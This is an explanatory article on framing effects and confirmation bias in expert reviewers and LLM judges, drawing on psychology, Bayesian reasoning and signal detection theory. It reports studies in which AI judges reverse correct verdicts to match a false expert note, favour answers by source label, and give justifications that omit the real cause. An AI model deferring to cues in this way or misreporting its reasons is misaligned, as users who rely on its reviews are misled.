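# Framing and Confirmation Bias in Expert Reviewers and Language Models

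## What framing and confirmation bias mean in expert review

Expert review is the judging of a piece of work, or a body of evidence, by someone trained to find its faults. Scientists review manuscripts for journals, fingerprint examiners compare prints, and programmers read each other's code before a company releases it. Besides the material itself, a reviewer usually sees an author's name, a colleague's earlier opinion or a leading question, and psychologists have long studied how these can change a judgement of the same material. Two of their terms, the framing effect and confirmation bias, now appear often in research on AI systems that review work, sometimes with looser meanings.

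Suppose a journal sends a reviewer a manuscript about a trial of a new drug, and the reviewer recommends publication. Suppose the same reviewer, with no memory of the first reading, then receives the same manuscript with a note that another journal has rejected it, and this time recommends rejection. The note is a *cue*, meaning anything that accompanies the reviewed material and hints at a verdict without changing the material. Unless the reviewer would have changed the recommendation anyway, the cue caused the change, and it could have done so in several different ways.

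### People and models as reviewers

The reviewer may be a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers. In a review, this includes the instructions, the manuscript and anything else the user pastes in, so the rejection note and the manuscript reach the model in the same prompt.

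An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades or classifies material in one pass, without tools. According to *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), such judges typically score single answers or choose between two, on criteria such as correctness and helpfulness. An *agent judge* can run code, open files or query data before it gives a verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that checks a database migration by opening the new database and confirming that all 200 rows arrived. An LLM judge can only read the drug manuscript's statistics section, while an agent judge could rerun the analysis on the authors' data.

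### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological literature, defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". The review also covers memory, so the bias can enter when people seek, interpret or remember evidence.

Confirmation bias first affects the search for evidence. With the rejection note in mind, the reviewer looks for the fatal flaw and never opens the appendix that might answer it. Nickerson reports that people tend to ask questions whose answer will be yes if their hypothesis is true. This habit is called the positive test strategy, and it also appears in Peter Wason's number-guessing task. It does the most harm when the answer would also be yes if the hypothesis were false. In one group of studies, people trying to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert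 asked some questions that extroverts and introverts would answer the same way, then took the answers as support for their hypothesis.

In interpretation, the reviewer sees the same passage both times but reads it differently. Nickerson explains the error with probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the manuscript is unsound, and D something the reviewer notices, such as an admission that the sample was small. D supports H only if the likelihood ratio, p(D | H) / p(D | not H), is above 1. If 40 percent of both unsound and sound manuscripts contain such an admission, the ratio is 1, and the admission should not change the reviewer's opinion. A reviewer who already suspects the paper may consider only how often unsound manuscripts contain the admission, and mark the paper down.

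Confirmation bias can affect memory, so a reviewer who writes the report a week after reading the paper may recall the weak control group but not the check that addressed it. Nickerson cites a mock-jury study by Pennington and Hastie in which participants were more likely to remember a statement as trial evidence if it fitted their verdict, even if nobody had made that statement at the trial.

Nickerson adds that this selectivity is mostly unwitting, a condition that is easy to overlook in experiments on language models. A lawyer who collects only the evidence that helps a client is doing a job, and so is a reviewer or model asked to make the best case for rejection. A one-sided report from any of them is not a sign of confirmation bias.

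Confirmation bias can also occur without a personal stake. *Motivated reasoning* is interpreting evidence to favour a conclusion one wants, as a reviewer might when a manuscript contradicts their own published theory. Nickerson treats this as one form of confirmation bias and stresses that people also test hypotheses one-sidedly when they don't care about the answer. A reviewer who reads the rejection note and has nothing to gain is an example of the second form. This form is also easier to look for in a language model, since doing so requires no assumption about what the model wants.

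### The framing effect

The framing effect comes from research on choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read a version that described the outcomes as lives saved, while another group of 155 read one that described them as deaths.

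| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live (72% chose it) | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people die (22% chose it) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

The two versions describe the same programmes. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and the two gambles are equivalent in the same way. All four options save 200 lives on average. Yet the majority switched from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people's tendency to avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and accept it when they see them as losses. They compare rewording the choice to looking at two mountains from a different spot, which should not reverse one's opinion of which is taller. They found the same reversal among university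 faculty and physicians, so expertise does not guarantee protection against it.

In this strict sense, a framing effect requires two logically equivalent presentations. For example, the drug manuscript's abstract might report that 90 of 100 patients had no side effects, or that 10 of 100 had them. A reviewer who approves the first version and rejects the second has shown a framing effect, which is hard to justify because both versions give the same information.

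The rejection note is different because it adds a claim, that another journal had turned the manuscript down, which the reviewer could not have worked out from the manuscript itself. Whether this information should affect the reviewer's judgment is a separate question from whether it did.

Research on language models often works between these two cases. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, define the framing effect as a change in a model's answers when the framing of the question changes but the evidence, and the fact it settles, stay the same. In one of their items, a person wants to sue a large chain whose local branch has closed for good, and the model must say which area of law the problem belongs to. Some versions ask whether it is a "courts" question, and others ask whether it is a "consumer" question. Others add a premise from the person's story, such as their annoyance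 at the closed shop. These questions are not equivalent, since the right answer is yes to one and no to another, but a reader who pays attention to the story will get all of them right.

For the manuscript, the matching first step would be to ask "Is this paper flawed?" instead of "Is this paper sound?", which changes only the question. The second would be to ask "Given the small sample, is this paper flawed?", which also draws the reviewer's attention to something already in the paper. The rejection note goes further by adding a fact from outside the paper.

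### Neighbouring biases

Several other biases could turn the reviewer's yes into a no.

*Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier number or verdict on a later judgement. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a real trial of the manuscript example and lists anchoring among the possible explanations of the result. It notes that even an obviously irrelevant anchor, such as a number from a wheel of fortune, can move people's estimates. If the note gave the earlier reviewers' average score as 3 out of 10, our reviewer might read the paper fairly but start from 3 and not raise the score enough.

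The *halo effect* occurs when an impression of the author influences the judgement of the work. A famous name on the title page would be a halo cue, but the rejection note is not, because it concerns the paper. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested something close to this in *The Silent Judge* by giving LLM judges the same answers with different labels. The judges most favoured answers labelled "Expert", followed by "Human", then "LLM", and then answers labelled as being of unknown origin.

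*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. It would explain the second verdict if the user had written "I think this paper is weak". Kim and colleagues distinguish it from framing because sycophancy comes from social pressure, whereas a framed question leads the model to reason from a false assumption. The distinction is sound, but the two can produce identical verdicts. One way to separate them is to attribute the same opinion to a stranger in one version of the prompt and to the user in the other. Even then, a model might treat the user's decision to include the stranger's opinion as a sign of what the user thinks.

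*Automation bias* is undue reliance on the output of an automated system. It would apply if the note reported that the journal's screening software had flagged the manuscript. Psychologists coined the term to describe people, so it fits awkwardly when a language model defers to another program.

### From a cue to a biased reading

In "framing-induced confirmation bias", a cue suggests a hypothesis and the reviewer then favours that hypothesis when handling the evidence. For example, a note that another journal rejected a paper suggests that the paper is weak, and the reviewer then searches for flaws, reads ambiguous passages as flaws or remembers the flaws best. "Framing" is used loosely here, since the cue is usually a claim rather than a rewording. A reviewer who sees the note and copies the other journal's verdict without reading the manuscript is showing deference rather than confirmation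 bias, because the reviewer hasn't weighed any evidence from the paper.

Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, proposed this two-step account for judgements of people and designed an experiment to separate the steps. Princeton students watched a film of a nine-year-old girl, Hannah, in either a poor urban district or a wealthy suburb. Those who rated her academic ability straight away put her at about her grade level, whichever film they had seen. Others first watched a second film, the same for everyone, in which she answered 25 test problems. The researchers scripted an inconsistent performance, with right and wrong answers on both easy and hard problems. After this film, the students who thought she was wealthy rated her above grade level, and those who thought she was poor rated her below it. Both groups cited the test as evidence. On this account,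 the label had little effect by itself but changed how the students interpreted the test.

The result is less reliable than its fame suggests. The journalist Claire Lehmann, in a 2015 *Quillette* article that Econlib excerpts, reports that two attempts at exact replication found the opposite, with people using the stereotype when they had no other information and dropping it once they had watched the child. The design still suits the question. For the manuscript, it would mean adding reviewers who see only the title, some with the rejection note and some without. If the note lowers their scores as much as it lowers the scores of reviewers who read the whole paper, there is no reason to think that biased reading caused the drop among those who read it.

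Studies of language models often leave out the second step. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) uses "confirmation bias" for a model's tendency to align its answers with the assumptions and cues in a prompt, and states that the term does not imply that models hold beliefs. In the test, the user states a belief and asks a yes-or-no question about it, and the researchers count the answers that agree. They pair the prompts so that a model that ignored the user's belief would agree half the time. This is a reasonable measure of agreement, but it is closer to a measure of sycophancy, as defined above, because it does not distinguish a model that weighed the evidence unfairly from one that weighed none.

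### The basic experiment

Most experiments on cues hold the item fixed, change the cue and compare the verdicts. Human reviewers remember what they have read, so they can't do the double reading in the manuscript example, and researchers split them into groups instead. Stelmakh and colleagues had 133 novice reviewers, mostly students, each assess one of 19 machine-learning papers. About half, chosen at random, were told on the first page of their copy that a leading conference had rejected the paper. Their overall scores averaged 0.78 points lower than the other reviewers' on a ten-point scale. Reviewers differ a good deal in taste and severity, so a comparison between groups needs many of them to detect an effect of this size.

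A language model can judge the same item twice in separate sessions and carry nothing over. Its answers do vary from run to run, though, so a single pair of verdicts proves little. Brown and colleagues had each agent judge assess an item three times without a cue and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a false note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Their main measure is the *harmful flip rate*:

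harmful flip rate = (verdicts right without the cue and wrong with it) / (verdicts right without the cue)

If a judge gets 100 items right without the note and 20 of those wrong with it, the rate is 20 percent. Taking majorities reduces the effect of chance on this figure but doesn't remove it, so it also helps to compare the result with that of a harmless note. In a separate test on one model, Brown and colleagues found that a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length, so the harm came from the note's claim.

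When a judge chooses between two answers, experimenters can swap cues such as labels without changing the answers. Marioriyad and colleagues call the share of verdicts that flip under such a swap the *verdict shift rate*. They also found that none of the judges' written justifications gave the label as a reason. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a similar study, some models did mention the label, and their verdicts still shifted substantially. Asking a reviewer what influenced the verdict is therefore a poor substitute for swapping the cues and comparing the verdicts.

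The comparison does not show what happens between the cue and the verdict. Stelmakh and colleagues could not tell whether their reviewers had anchored on the rejection, deferred to the presumably more experienced people behind it or read the paper with a bias against it. Agent judges leave a record of what they looked at, so Brown and colleagues had a panel of three language models compare the records of the cued and uncued runs behind each harmful flip. For the two Claude models among the judges, the panel attributed 67 and 75 percent of the flips to what the researchers call over-trust, in which the judge investigated much as it had without the cue, wrote out the correct conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. Brown and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias, but by Nickerson's definition most of it looks more like deference, because the judge searched for and interpreted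 the evidence soundly until the last step.

A changed verdict also does not show which of the two verdicts was wrong. To determine that, the experimenter needs the *ground truth*, the correct verdict established independently of the reviewer. Brown and colleagues had it because automatic checks could determine whether each task had succeeded. Nobody has the ground truth for the drug manuscript, which the other journal may have had good reason to reject.

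## When a reviewer should be swayed by context

If the other journal had good reason to reject the manuscript, its rejection is evidence that a reviewer should consider. We can call a changed verdict biased only if we know how much it should have changed. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that measuring bias requires an optimal model to compare people with. They use Bayesian belief revision, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change an opinion.

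### What an earlier verdict is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10 percent chance that an item is faulty gives odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds of a fault after the evidence = odds of a fault before it × p(evidence | faulty) / p(evidence | sound)

The last term is the likelihood ratio from Nickerson's account of biased interpretation. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of a fault.

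Suppose one item in ten is faulty. An earlier check, perhaps by a colleague, clears 30 percent of faulty items and 90 percent of sound ones, so a clearance should cut the odds of a fault to a third (0.3/0.9). The reviewer's own test flags 80 percent of faulty items and 20 percent of sound ones, so a flag should multiply the odds by 4 (0.8/0.2).

| Evidence counted | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
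|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| The reviewer's flag | 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 | 31% |
| The flag and the clearance | 1/9 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/27 | 13% |
| The flag, and the clearance twice | 1/9 × 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/81 | 5% |

Counting items gives the same answers. Of 1,000 items, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, and the reviewer flags 80 of the faulty ones and 180 of the sound ones. So 80 of the 260 flagged items, or 31 percent, are faulty. The earlier check had cleared 24 of those 80 faulty items and 162 of those 180 sound ones, so among the 186 flagged items it had cleared, 24, or 13 percent, are faulty. A reviewer who rejects anything with more than a 25 percent chance of a fault should therefore let the clearance change the verdict on a flagged item from reject to accept.

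The 5 percent figure counts the clearance twice, which is an easy mistake to make. The reviewer takes the clearance into account and tells the editor that the chance of a fault is 13 percent. The editor has the same clearance on file, assumes that the reviewer's figure is based on the manuscript alone, and lowers it to 5 percent.

Some cues deserve no weight. If the earlier check clears half of the faulty items and half of the sound ones, its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 31 percent. Commonly, a cue deserves some weight, but less than the reviewer thinks. Suppose the reviewer believes that the colleague clears only 10 percent of faulty items, when the true figure is 30. The assumed ratio is then 1/9, and the probability comes out at 5 percent. Counting the true ratio twice would give the same result, so the final verdict can't show which of the two errors occurred.

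The multiplication also assumes that the two checks err independently, so the reviewer is as likely to find a fault the colleague missed as any other fault. If both relied on the same statistics software, they would tend to miss the same faults, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than the table indicates.

These calculations apply to the false expert note that Brown and colleagues gave their agent judges. The judges could not know that the note was false, and an expert's opinion normally deserves considerable weight. But they could inspect the result themselves. Suppose a judge starts at even odds, finds evidence of a fault with a likelihood ratio of 100, and then reads that an expert disagrees, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The odds are still about 11 to 1 that the item is faulty, so a judge that reverses its verdict has given the note too much weight.

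### When to set an informative cue aside

A reviewer can be asked how likely the item is to be faulty, all things considered, or only what their own examination shows. The clearance should affect the first answer but not the second. An editor who wants to combine several opinions needs the second answer, because multiplying the reviewers' likelihood ratios is safe only if each ratio reflects that reviewer's own examination.

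In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Department of Justice, recommended that forensic examiners rely only on task-relevant information. Information is task-relevant, roughly, if an examiner needs it to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by an accepted method. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, since the surface affects how the ridges look, but does not need to know that the suspect has confessed.

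Suspects who confess are presumably guilty more often than those who don't, so an examiner who leaned towards a match after hearing about a confession might be right more often. But the rule makes sense even if every examiner weighs the confession correctly, because the jury will hear about it too. If the confession has already influenced the examiner, the jury will count it twice, once as a confession and once as what looks like independent scientific evidence.

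Fairness is another reason to set a cue aside. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gave from their own stated figures, as people's were in an earlier study. Yet the models, like people, harshly rated the competence and morality of a person who had given the same kind of answer. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but it may also reflect a norm against judging individuals by the statistics of their group. Journals that hide authors' names apply a similar norm, since an author's university might predict a paper's quality and still be an unfair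 reason to accept it.

The same experiment suggests that near-Bayesian answers can be fragile, because Claude's answers changed with the order of the questions, which should have made no difference. When the researchers first asked Claude how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a final probability of 100 percent in all 210 sessions. When they asked that question last, the median was 95 percent.

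### What the choice of words reveals

A reviewer may have good reason to be swayed even by framing in the strict sense, though this looks harder to defend because the two versions are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence alone doesn't make being swayed a mistake. The frames must also be *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker picked.

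Speakers do not choose between equivalent descriptions at random. McKenzie and Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was fuller before. Similarly, people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat", and on this account the first label suggests that the meat is leaner than usual. A shopper who responds to that suggestion is using information about how the product compares with others, and need not have misunderstood the percentages.

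Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested the idea on sentences of the form "girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally claims equality but treats boys as the standard. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a report with the sentence in one order or the other and then said who was naturally better at maths. A separate test measured how well they could infer a writer's opinion from such sentences. Those who named the group used as the standard averaged 80 percent on this test, against 70 percent for the rest. So people who were better at inferring a writer's opinion were more likely to answer in line with the framing, as the leakage account predicts.

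This explains the effect better than it justifies it. The participants had evidence that girls and boys perform equally well, and they could learn from the word order at most what the writer took for granted. Even a correct inference about the writer can be a poor reason to change one's mind about girls' and boys' ability in mathematics.

Whether a reviewer should be swayed by the wording of a question depends largely on who chose it and how. An editor who asks "Is this paper flawed?" may have noticed something, so it is sensible to look again. If the journal's software sends that question with every manuscript, the wording carries no information about this one. Experimenters who assign the wording at random know that it is uninformative, but their reviewers usually don't. A language model is in the same position as those reviewers, since the prompt may not show whether a person wrote the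 question for this manuscript or a program attached it to thousands. The leakage defence is therefore fairly good for a reviewer who responds a little to a leading question, but much weaker for one who disregards clear evidence in the manuscript.

### Prior belief as a guide to quality

Reviewers also bring their own expectations. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that scientists rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs, and argued that this may be justified under Bayes' rule. Good studies usually get the right answer, so a result that looks wrong is some evidence that the study was not a good one.

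Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a drug works. Suppose also that half of all trials are good and reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half are poor and reach it only 50 percent of the time. A good trial would report that the drug works with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If a trial reports that the drug works, the chance that the trial is good therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26 percent. If it reports that the drug does not work, that chance rises to 62 percent. The reviewer is therefore right to rate the quality of the two reports differently, even if their methods sections are identical.

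Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, cite Koehler among others for a consensus that it can be rational to rate a study partly by how well its findings fit one's prior beliefs. Even Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, whose 1979 experiment on the death penalty is the classic demonstration of biased evaluation, accepted this. They compared it to doubting a report of a miraculous virgin birth.

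The defence of letting a study's result sway a reviewer applies only to quality that the reviewer cannot see. If the manuscript describes how the researchers assigned patients to groups, the result is no reason to mark that description down. The result may still be a reason to suspect another problem, such as an error in the data that no reader could detect.

A more serious mistake is to use the same prior belief twice, first to discount the trial and then as the starting point for updating. In the example, trials of unknown quality report success 70 percent of the time when a drug works and 30 percent when it doesn't. The result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 and should raise the reviewer's belief in the drug from 10 to 21 percent. If the reviewer first lowers the trial's chance of being good to 26 percent because the result is surprising, and then uses that lower figure to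 weigh the result, belief rises only to 15 percent. This is close to what Lord, Ross and Lepper called their participants' "sin", which was to judge evidence by a belief and then use that evidence to strengthen the same belief.

Reviewers who discount evidence against their current view will also be influenced by the order in which they read the evidence. A reviewer who starts at 50 percent and reads two equally reliable trials with opposite results should still be at 50 percent afterwards. With the discount, the reviewer ends at 54 percent if the favourable trial comes first and at 46 percent if it comes last. What a person may reasonably believe should depend on the total evidence, not on the order in which it arrived. Kelly (2008) uses this argument in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* against Lord, Ross and Lepper's concession.

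The Cultural Cognition Project, the psychologist Dan Kahan's research group, points out that people who let prior beliefs influence how much weight they give new evidence may still reach the truth, but more slowly than if they had judged its weight independently. If their prior beliefs entirely determine that weight, they never correct a mistake. Koehler's defence therefore covers a reviewer who says "I doubt this trial was done well", but not one who then counts that doubt as new evidence against the drug.

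### When the same evidence drives people apart

In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. Psychologists call this *belief polarization*, and many have regarded it as plainly irrational.

Kelly distinguishes two ways in which a prior belief can affect how someone treats new evidence. A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder concludes that any study suggesting otherwise must be misleading, and looks no further. Kelly regards that as indefensible. The participants in these experiments instead read unwelcome studies more closely, and many of the faults they found were real. If a reviewer has heard that a paper is weak, looks harder than usual and finds an error in the main table, that error is a good reason to reject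 the paper, even though suspicion led the reviewer to find it.

Close reading also helps reviewers find rival explanations. If treated patients did better, a reviewer who doubts the drug is more likely to ask whether those patients were healthier to begin with. For a reviewer who has thought of that possibility, the result is weaker evidence that the drug works, and the reviewer is right to say so. A reviewer who never thought of it can reasonably be more confident in the drug. Kelly compares this to how scientists put more effort into results that don't fit a theory than into those that do.

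When people scrutinize some evidence more closely than the rest, they end up with a lopsided collection of faults and explanations. In Kelly's view, people who don't know this is happening may still hold reasonable beliefs, but once they learn of it they should become less confident in the view they started with. This matters more for reviewing than for private opinion because an editor compares papers. A paper that came with a rejection note will show more faults than an equally good paper that didn't, so the comparison is unfair even if every criticism is accurate.

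Jern and colleagues show that ideal reasoners can polarize even without uneven scrutiny. In their example, a patient has one of four diseases, two in class L and two in class Y, and treatment depends only on the class. A test indicates the correct disease 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Dr. A and Dr. B agree on all of this but disagree about how common the diseases are.

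| | L1 | L2 | Y2 | Y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. A's starting probabilities | 5% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Dr. B's starting probabilities | 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% |

Dr. A is 65 percent confident that the disease is in class Y, and Dr. B is equally confident that it is in class L. Two tests come back, one naming L1 and the other Y1, so at least one is wrong. Dr. A considers L1 very unlikely and so mostly discounts the test that named it, while Dr. B does the same with the test that named Y1. By Bayes' rule, each doctor's confidence in their original class rises to 82 percent.

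Jern and colleagues prove that two ideal reasoners who agree on what the evidence would look like under each hypothesis must update their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if something besides the hypothesis affects the evidence or its meaning, such as which disease within a class the patient has. For the drug manuscript, this might be whether the sponsor hides bad results. Two reviewers who disagree about the sponsor could read the same favorable data and draw opposite conclusions.

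They then tried the medical problem on 417 people. Among those who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more certain when the ideal reasoner would, compared with 22 percent in a control group whose tests should not have affected their certainty. When the researchers left out that question, the most common response was to become less certain, although the ideal reasoner would become more certain. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people and got similar proportions. On average, though, certainty rose barely more than in the control group, so people polarized less than ideal reasoners would.

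This is decent evidence that people sometimes use background beliefs sensibly. It doesn't show that participants in the older studies did, as Jern and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows what those participants assumed. Background beliefs also can't justify every pattern of response. Someone who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green cannot be following Bayes' rule. A reviewer makes the same mistake by treating a small sample as a sign of weakness and a large one as a sign that the authors were looking for a trivial effect.

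Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, raises another objection to the standard Bayesian defence. On the usual assumptions, people's present confidence must match the average confidence they expect to have later. If reviewers can tell in advance that reading a paper will make them more negative, they should be more negative already, so their background beliefs don't make predictable polarization rational. Dorst thinks it can still be rational because some evidence is harder to interpret when it points one way than the other. Searching for a flaw is plausibly such a case, since a reviewer who finds one knows what it means, but a reviewer who finds none can't be sure whether the paper is sound or the search was poor.

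### Separating skill from caution

An experimenter who knows which items are faulty can test whether a cue made reviewers worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, or only more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory provides a measure of each, calculated from the hit rate (the share of faulty items flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound items flagged).

The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of faultiness, that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound items and one for faulty items, and that the reviewer flags everything above a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The *criterion*, or c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

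d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A negative c means the reviewer is inclined to flag, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to.

Suppose reviewers flag 80 percent of faulty items and 60 percent of sound ones. When they also see a note that a senior colleague has already approved the work, they flag 50 percent of faulty items and 27 percent of sound ones.

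| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 80% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | −½ × (0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55 |
| With the note | 50% | 27% | 0 − (−0.61) = 0.61 | −½ × (0 − 0.61) = +0.31 |

Sensitivity has stayed near 0.6, so the reviewers are about as good as before at telling faulty items from sound ones, but they now demand more evidence before flagging an item. They miss 50 of every 100 faulty items instead of 20, and raise 27 false alarms per 100 sound items instead of 60. A miss is a *false assurance* if the reviewer declares the item sound.

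Accuracy alone would be misleading here. If one item in ten is faulty, the note raises the share of correct verdicts from 44 to 71 percent, because most items are sound and reviewers correctly pass more of them with the note. A company that counted only correct verdicts would conclude that the note had improved its reviewers, even though they missed two and a half times as many faults.

Bayes' rule can also show whether the shift was too large. If a cue makes a fault less likely, an ideal reviewer should raise the criterion by an amount the theory specifies. In the example, the reviewers behaved as if the note had multiplied the odds of a fault by about 0.6. If the note were a real clearance that multiplied the odds by 1/3, their shift would be too small. In an experiment that attaches the note to faulty and sound items alike, the note carries no information, so any shift lowers accuracy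 on one kind of item or the other, although reviewers who believe the note are not being foolish.

The two measures don't show how a reviewer reached a verdict. A reviewer who reads every doubtful passage a little more kindly because of the note will have a higher c and the same d′, and so will one who reads fairly but then demands more proof of a fault. A fall in d′ is more informative. It would occur if some reviewers copied the note instead of examining the items, since a copied verdict is the same for faulty and sound items.

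### Six predictions

Bayesian theory and the research on people lead to six predictions about how cues affect reviewers. Some of these predictions would also hold for an ideal reviewer.

1. Cues matter more when the material is ambiguous. A cue with a ratio of 1/3 lowers a 50 percent chance of a fault to 25 percent, but a 99 percent chance only to 97. Jern and colleagues note that people need prior beliefs to make sense of ambiguous evidence, and Darley and Gross wrote Hannah's mixed test performance to leave room for them.

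2. Evidence against the suggested verdict gets harsher scrutiny. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, took up Lord, Ross and Lepper's proposal that people accept agreeable arguments at face value and pick apart the others. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, found that 94 participants rated a study's methods more highly when its result confirmed their expectation.

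3. Confident and credible cues have more influence. This follows from Bayes' rule, since the verdict of a reliable source has a likelihood ratio further from 1, and Kelly's example of strong evidence is the word of a highly reliable authority. Confidence deserves weight only if confident sources are right more often, which a reviewer may have no means of checking.

4. Expertise offers little protection. Tversky and Kahneman found framing effects among physicians, and Koehler found that scientists favoured agreeable results. The question is not closed, however. Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, lists the role of expert judgement among the unsettled issues in research on political bias.

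5. Reviewers do not report the influence. This follows if, as Nickerson holds, the bias is mostly unwitting. Holmes and colleagues asked participants to copy out whatever had most influenced their answer. Among those who left out the sentences comparing girls and boys, the share who said boys were better at maths was 77 percent with one word order and 35 percent with the other. Among those who cited them, it was 51 and 29 percent. Against the prediction, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, report that people can sometimes see their own bias and approve of it.

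6. Having a stake in the verdict adds to the effect. Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, counts keeping a good opinion of oneself among the goals that can unconsciously bend a person's assessment of facts. The evidence is mixed. In a second experiment with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues told some of them that one answer would mean higher taxes for them, and found no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs.

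## Experiments on reviewers of research

In some experiments, researchers give groups of peer reviewers versions of a manuscript with different findings, so that one group probably likes the result and another probably doesn't. Any bias then comes from the reviewers' own beliefs or preferences. In other experiments, the manuscript stays the same and the researchers add a cue, such as an earlier rejection or a famous author's name. Most tests of language models also add a cue, so the second kind of experiment is the closer human comparison.

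### Findings that suit or offend the reviewer

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) chose a dispute on which the reviewers' beliefs were easy to guess. Some psychologists had argued that children rewarded for an activity lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who used rewards widely in classrooms, denied this. Mahoney invented a study in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and sent it to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal, 67 of whom returned a review.

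All the reviewers received the same introduction and methods. In the positive version, the rewarded children kept their interest after the rewards ended, as a behaviourist would hope. For the negative version, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the graph, so the same data counted against rewards. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion section interpreted in favour of rewards for one group and against them for the other.

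The manuscript also contained an accidental error. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The table shows how many reviewers pointed this out and the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 means accept with major revisions and 4 means accept with minor ones.

| Version | Reviewers | Rating of methods | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
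|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Negative results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated identical methods much lower when the results were negative than when they were positive. Both groups rated the topic about equally relevant, so negative results did not lower every rating. Reviewers who saw no results gave ratings as high as those who saw positive ones, which suggests that negative results lowered ratings more than positive results raised them. But reviewers who saw no results may have given the authors the benefit of the doubt.

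The error is the most interesting part of the study because it was real in every version, so the reviewers who disliked the results did not invent it. They seem to have read more closely, which is the uneven scrutiny that Kelly describes. But the percentages represent only 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. If one more reader of the positive version had noticed the error, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

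Reviewers of the same version also disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.30 on the recommendation and 0.03 on the methods. The reviewers had expected about 0.7 for both. When individuals differ this much, groups of 12 to 14 can easily differ by chance.

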